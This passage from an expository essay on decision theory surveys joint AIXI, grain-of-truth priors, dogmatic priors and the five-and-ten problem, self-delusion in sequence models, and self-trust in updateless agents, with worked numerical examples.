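Joint AIXI lacks a grain of truth because no program in its prior computes what joint AIXI does. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask what it can learn if its acts may follow any sequence. They test it on a very simple environment, in which each observation copies the preceding act. For some sequences of acts, joint AIXI never fully learns this rule. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of observations falls towards zero, whereas ordinary AIXI's stays above a fixed positive number.

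No program can generate those sequences, and joint AIXI might never choose them, so the result doesn't show that the agent would behave badly in practice. The problem arises partly because some programs in the prior stop producing output, which makes the probabilities of the next symbol add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the agent learn the copying environment and every other deterministic environment that keeps running. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments involving chance, but they leave the question open.

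Meulemans and colleagues restore the grain of truth by giving the programs an oracle. Their agents have a prior over universes, where a universe is a joint description of an agent and its surroundings. The prior must also have a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that it gives positive probability to every finite history followed by any act. This removes the 0/0 for acts an agent is sure it won't take. The condition is easy to meet, for example by including a universe in which everything happens at random. Under both conditions, the agent's predictions of its own acts and observations approach the truth.

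These agents choose by conditional expectation, so they can treat their own acts as evidence about similar agents. In one example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither knows that they are identical. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's strategy is an independent draw from the same prior.

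Let β be an agent's current probability that the other is a copy, and c the chance that an independent opponent cooperates this round. Then

E(cooperate) = 2β + (1 − β) · 2c

E(defect) = β + (1 − β) · (1 + 2c).

Cooperating is better by 2β − 1, so the agent cooperates once it is more than half sure that it faces a copy. Rounds of mutual defection make this more likely, because an independent opponent would have had to match its moves by chance. If m is the prior weight of strategies that would have defected in every round so far, then

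β = α / (α + (1 − α) · m).

Suppose m is 1 at the start, then 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21 after one, two and three rounds, and that it never falls below 0.1. For an agent with α = 0.2, β is 0.20 at the start, then 0.31, 0.43 and 0.54, so the agent defects three times and cooperates from then on. With α = 0.05, β never rises above about 0.34, and both agents defect forever.

The agents' experience fits their beliefs in either case, so the prior decides whether they cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues favour a high α, because a universe with two copies of one agent takes less information to describe than a universe with two different agents. But they acknowledge that a prior could link an agent's policy to its surroundings in ways unrelated to similarity. The agent that takes the $10 bill only when damaged by a cosmic ray believes in such a link, and the grain-of-truth condition does not remove that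 belief.

### Acts the agent never tries

A grain of truth makes an agent's predictions accurate about what actually happens, but not necessarily about the results of options it never tries. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic" prior, which gives a high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from a certain policy leads to hell, a state with no reward ever again. For almost any computable policy, however foolish, some version of AIXI's prior makes AIXI follow it as long as the policy keeps earning a little reward.

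A version of the five-and-ten problem shows why learning doesn't help. Every day, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It gives probability 0.4 to the truth, that the ten always pays $10, and 0.6 to the hypothesis that taking the ten even once ends all its income. It therefore expects an average of $4 a day from taking the ten and $5 a day from taking the five, so it takes the five. Both hypotheses predict that the five pays $5, so their probabilities never change.

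This agent has a very large grain of truth, and its calculation already includes the value of learning which hypothesis is right. Patience doesn't help it either. An agent that merely thinks the ten is probably forged will try it if enough rounds remain, because it would lose only one day's income if the ten were forged. The dogmatic agent believes it would also be risking the income of every later day, so a longer future raises the possible loss and the possible gain equally.

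Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make each agent's policy a best response and that the agent's experience never contradicts. They define the expectation of an act with probability zero much as Kreps and Wilson did, as the limit of beliefs that give every act positive probability. But they don't require independent slips, so an agent can still expect to get nothing if it takes the ten. Always taking the five can therefore be a best response, as it can in a self-confirming equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's players avoid the worst of these mistaken beliefs because they know their own payoffs and see every move.

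A stricter definition by Meulemans and colleagues has all the agents judge untaken acts by one shared distribution over universes. That distribution comes from outside the theory, for instance from the agents' designers, so using it means assuming an answer to what an untaken act would bring about.

An agent could also use Thompson sampling, in which it draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and for a while does what would be best if it were true. The dogmatic agent would draw the true hypothesis 40 per cent of the time, and would then take the ten and discover its mistake, but it would be just as likely to take the ten if hell were real.

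*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, replaces the prior with conditions on what an agent tests. The agent faces an endless series of choices, and each time it picks an option and estimates the payoff. A hypothesis is any quickly computable rule that recommends an option and predicts what it will pay. Roughly, the theory has two requirements:

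1. In the long run, the agent's estimates don't exceed its actual payoffs on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the payoffs in these tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

The agent that believes the ten is a forgery, takes the five and estimates $5 has to test the rule "take the ten and get $10", because the rule predicts more than $5. Every test pays the predicted $10, so the agent can't keep rejecting the rule. It could avoid the second requirement by estimating $10 for the five, but then it would violate the first. In the long run it must therefore earn $10 a round on average. The tests can become very rare. If the agent tested the rule in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would run only 20 tests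 in the first million rounds.

Unlike random exploration, this approach gives the agent a reason for each test, since it needn't try an act that no hypothesis recommends. But a pilot who met the second requirement would have to try flying at the ground, because some simple rule recommends it and predicts a very good result. The theory suits choices whose bad results the agent can survive. It also allows an agent to keep making a bad choice if testing an alternative has a different result from choosing it regularly, as it would with a cashier who honours the $10 bill only for agents that normally prefer it.

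### One's own acts as interventions

An agent's past acts can mislead it too. In *Shaking the Foundations* (2021), Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind discuss sequence models, which learn to continue a record of events, as language models continue a text. Suppose such a model learns from records of experts and then acts by predicting what an expert would do next. Each act is added to the record the model continues. If the model treats the act as an expert's, it infers that the expert had a reason for it, and so takes its own guess as evidence about the world. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion.

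Suppose there are two slot machines, one of which pays on 80 per cent of pulls and the other on 20 per cent. Experts know which is which and pull the good one 90 per cent of the time. The model doesn't know, and at first considers the two equally likely to be good. After an act and its result, Bayes' rule gives

P(left is good | act, result) ∝ P(left is good) · P(act | left is good) · P(result | act, left is good).

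The model pulls the left machine, which pays nothing. That result is four times as likely if the left machine is bad as if it is good. But an expert would be nine times as likely to pull the left machine if it were good. Together these give odds of 9 to 4 that the left machine is good, so the model is more confident that the machine is good after failing than before. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating the model's own acts as interventions, which means leaving out the middle factor, P(act | left is good). The second and third columns below show both methods if the model keeps pulling the left machine and getting nothing.

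| Failed pulls | Updates on its acts as an expert's | Treats its acts as interventions | Allows that it may be a novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 20% | 37% |
| 2 | 84% | 6% | 20% |
| 3 | 92% | 2% | 10% |

The last column is for a model that still updates on its own acts but initially assigns an even chance to the player being a novice who pulls at random. This model also learns from its failures, though more slowly. The deluded model lacks a grain of truth because its prior includes only universes in which the player knows which machine is good. Updating on one's own acts is therefore less dangerous for an agent whose prior includes a correct description of its own ignorance.

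Meulemans and colleagues consider but reject the interventional method. They want an agent to learn about its copies from its own choices, and they note that current sequence models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent that treated its acts as interventions would ignore the real correlation between its move and its twin's. It might still cooperate, but for a worse reason. If its prior includes an environment that copies its move, a long run of matching moves can convince it that its cooperation causes its twin's, a false belief that its experience never contradicts.

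Wyeth and Hutter describe a mixture that combines the two approaches. Each program in it may use acts in any way to predict observations, including as evidence, but its weight changes only according to how well it predicts the observations, not the acts. Up to a constant factor, the mixture gives every sequence of observations at least as much probability as both AIXI's prior and joint AIXI's prior do. It therefore learns the copying environment whatever acts the agent takes.

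For the present choice, the interventional method has the same effect as Price's condition, so it corrects the cosmic-ray agent but not the agent that believes the ten is a forgery.

### Trusting one's later opinions

The deluded model trusted an act that had no knowledge behind it. In "Belief and the Will" (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle about when to trust one's own later opinions. His Reflection principle says that

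P(A | my later probability for A will be r) = r.

If a person thinks that tomorrow morning she is equally likely to assign rain a probability of 0.9 or 0.3, she should assign it 0.6 now. Van Fraassen defended this principle, known as Reflection, with a betting argument. If an agent violates it, a bookmaker who knows the agent's present opinions can offer bets now and later that together guarantee the agent a loss.

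The principle has well-known counterexamples. David Christensen imagined someone who has taken a drug that will soon make her certain that she can fly. She shouldn't believe now that she'll be able to fly just because she will be certain of it later. William Talbott pointed out that a person who remembers having spaghetti last night will probably have forgotten in a year, and will then give it a probability based only on how often he eats spaghetti. He shouldn't lower his probability today for that reason. Philosophers usually respond by limiting the principle to later opinions that come from learning something true, reasoning well about it and forgetting nothing.

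The cosmic-ray agent treats itself as Christensen treats the person on the drug. When it supposes that it takes the ten, it also supposes that its judgement has failed. That inference would be sensible if the agent had independent evidence of damage, but its only evidence is an act that a sound agent would have good reason to choose.

### Trusting one's later choices

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies trust in later choices instead of later opinions. In the paper's terms, an agent at one moment trusts itself at another if it wouldn't change what it does then, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them. Causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem, because before the prediction a causal agent would like to become an agent that takes one box.

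Demski and colleagues prove three results about updateless decision theory, which chooses responses by their expected utility before any observation. The first concerns a version that selects a complete policy at once. If a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behavior, every policy that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and has no later choice to trust.

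The second result is about a version that selects one response at a time. Such an agent may want to modify itself because it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and is told each time whether this is the first or second try. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5 and a mixture pays nothing. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it presses red on the other try, it expects $4 from red and $2 from green, so it presses red. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each part of it also looks at least as good when judged alone, though they concede that this nearly assumes the conclusion.

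Their third result has the agent reason about how it will choose. The agent knows that its later act will be whichever has the highest expected utility, but not which act that is. Each self-modification can change only one later response, and the agent's choices must still fit together. The strongest assumption, Faith in Joint Argmax, is in simplified form that

E(utility | I take whichever act comes out best) ≥ the highest E(utility | I take a) for any act a.

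Suppose the agent now expects 10 from one later act and 6 from another, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it will miscalculate and take the worse one. It then expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 from leaving the choice until later, so the assumption fails and the agent would rather commit to the better act in advance. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call their proofs sketches, and note that an agent that forms expectations about its own expectations also faces problems of self-reference.

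An updateless agent with limited computing power has a further problem, because it relies on its earliest beliefs and these can be almost arbitrary. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to act on what it learns unless it has a reason not to. In their example, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid on heads. Paying is the better policy if the chance of heads is below 10/11. Suppose the agent first sees practice tosses of the coin, whose bias it doesn't know. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them.

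They conjecture that further coherence conditions would make a version of logical induction reason this way. One is that the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations. Another, from Martín Soto, is that an agent should believe each instance of a general claim about as strongly as it believes the claim.

Too little self-trust can also keep an agent from learning about itself. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that plan a few steps ahead and rely on predictions of their own behaviour after that. In the game Rabinowicz used, a player can stop and get 9, or continue towards a later choice between 0 and 10. Suppose a player who looks one step ahead is sure that the other player will let the game continue, but predicts that its own final choice will be random. It expects 5 from continuing, so it stops. It would have chosen the 10, but it never reaches that choice, so it never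 corrects its prediction. Looking further ahead solves the problem, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents whose planning horizon grows without limit end up choosing almost optimally, judged by their own beliefs. With a fixed horizon, they need an extra assumption, roughly that relying on self-predictions does only slightly more harm after an unusual act than after a usual one. They show that this assumption fails for priors that favour short programs in the way AIXI's does.

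### Trusting the reasons for an act one is only considering

Faith in Joint Argmax applies only to whichever act comes out best, so it doesn't constrain what an agent expects from the other acts. The agent that believes the ten is a forgery can therefore satisfy it. That agent expects $5 from its best act, is sure it will take that act, and sees no reason to modify itself, so its self-trust keeps the mistaken belief in place.

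A stronger condition would require the agent to trust its reasons for any act it considers. When it supposes that it takes the ten, it would assume that it does so because the ten looked better and that its judgement was sound. The cosmic-ray agent would then stop inferring that it had been damaged, value the ten at $10 and take it. At the Troll Bridge, an agent would assume that it crosses because it expects to gain, in which case the bridge holds. But it would have to keep that assumption even if it could prove that crossing leads to an explosion.

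However, this condition makes bad acts look good. Suppose an agent thinks the ten is 99 per cent likely to be a forgery, and would have good reason to take it only after inspecting it and finding it genuine. If the agent assumes that it takes the ten for good reasons, it will conclude that the bill is genuine and worth $10. If it then takes the bill without inspecting it, it gives up $5 for something worth ten cents by its own estimate. Similarly, a pilot who assumed that she would fly at the ground only for a very good reason would conclude that flying at the ground is a very good idea. This is the cosmic-ray agent's mistake in reverse, since these agents also judge an act by what would explain it, but they assume that the explanation is a good reason.

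The agent could avoid this by holding its current reasons fixed. But if those reasons favour the five, it already knows it has no good reason to take the ten, so the trust doesn't apply. It then needs an estimate of what the ten would bring that doesn't depend on its reasons for taking it.
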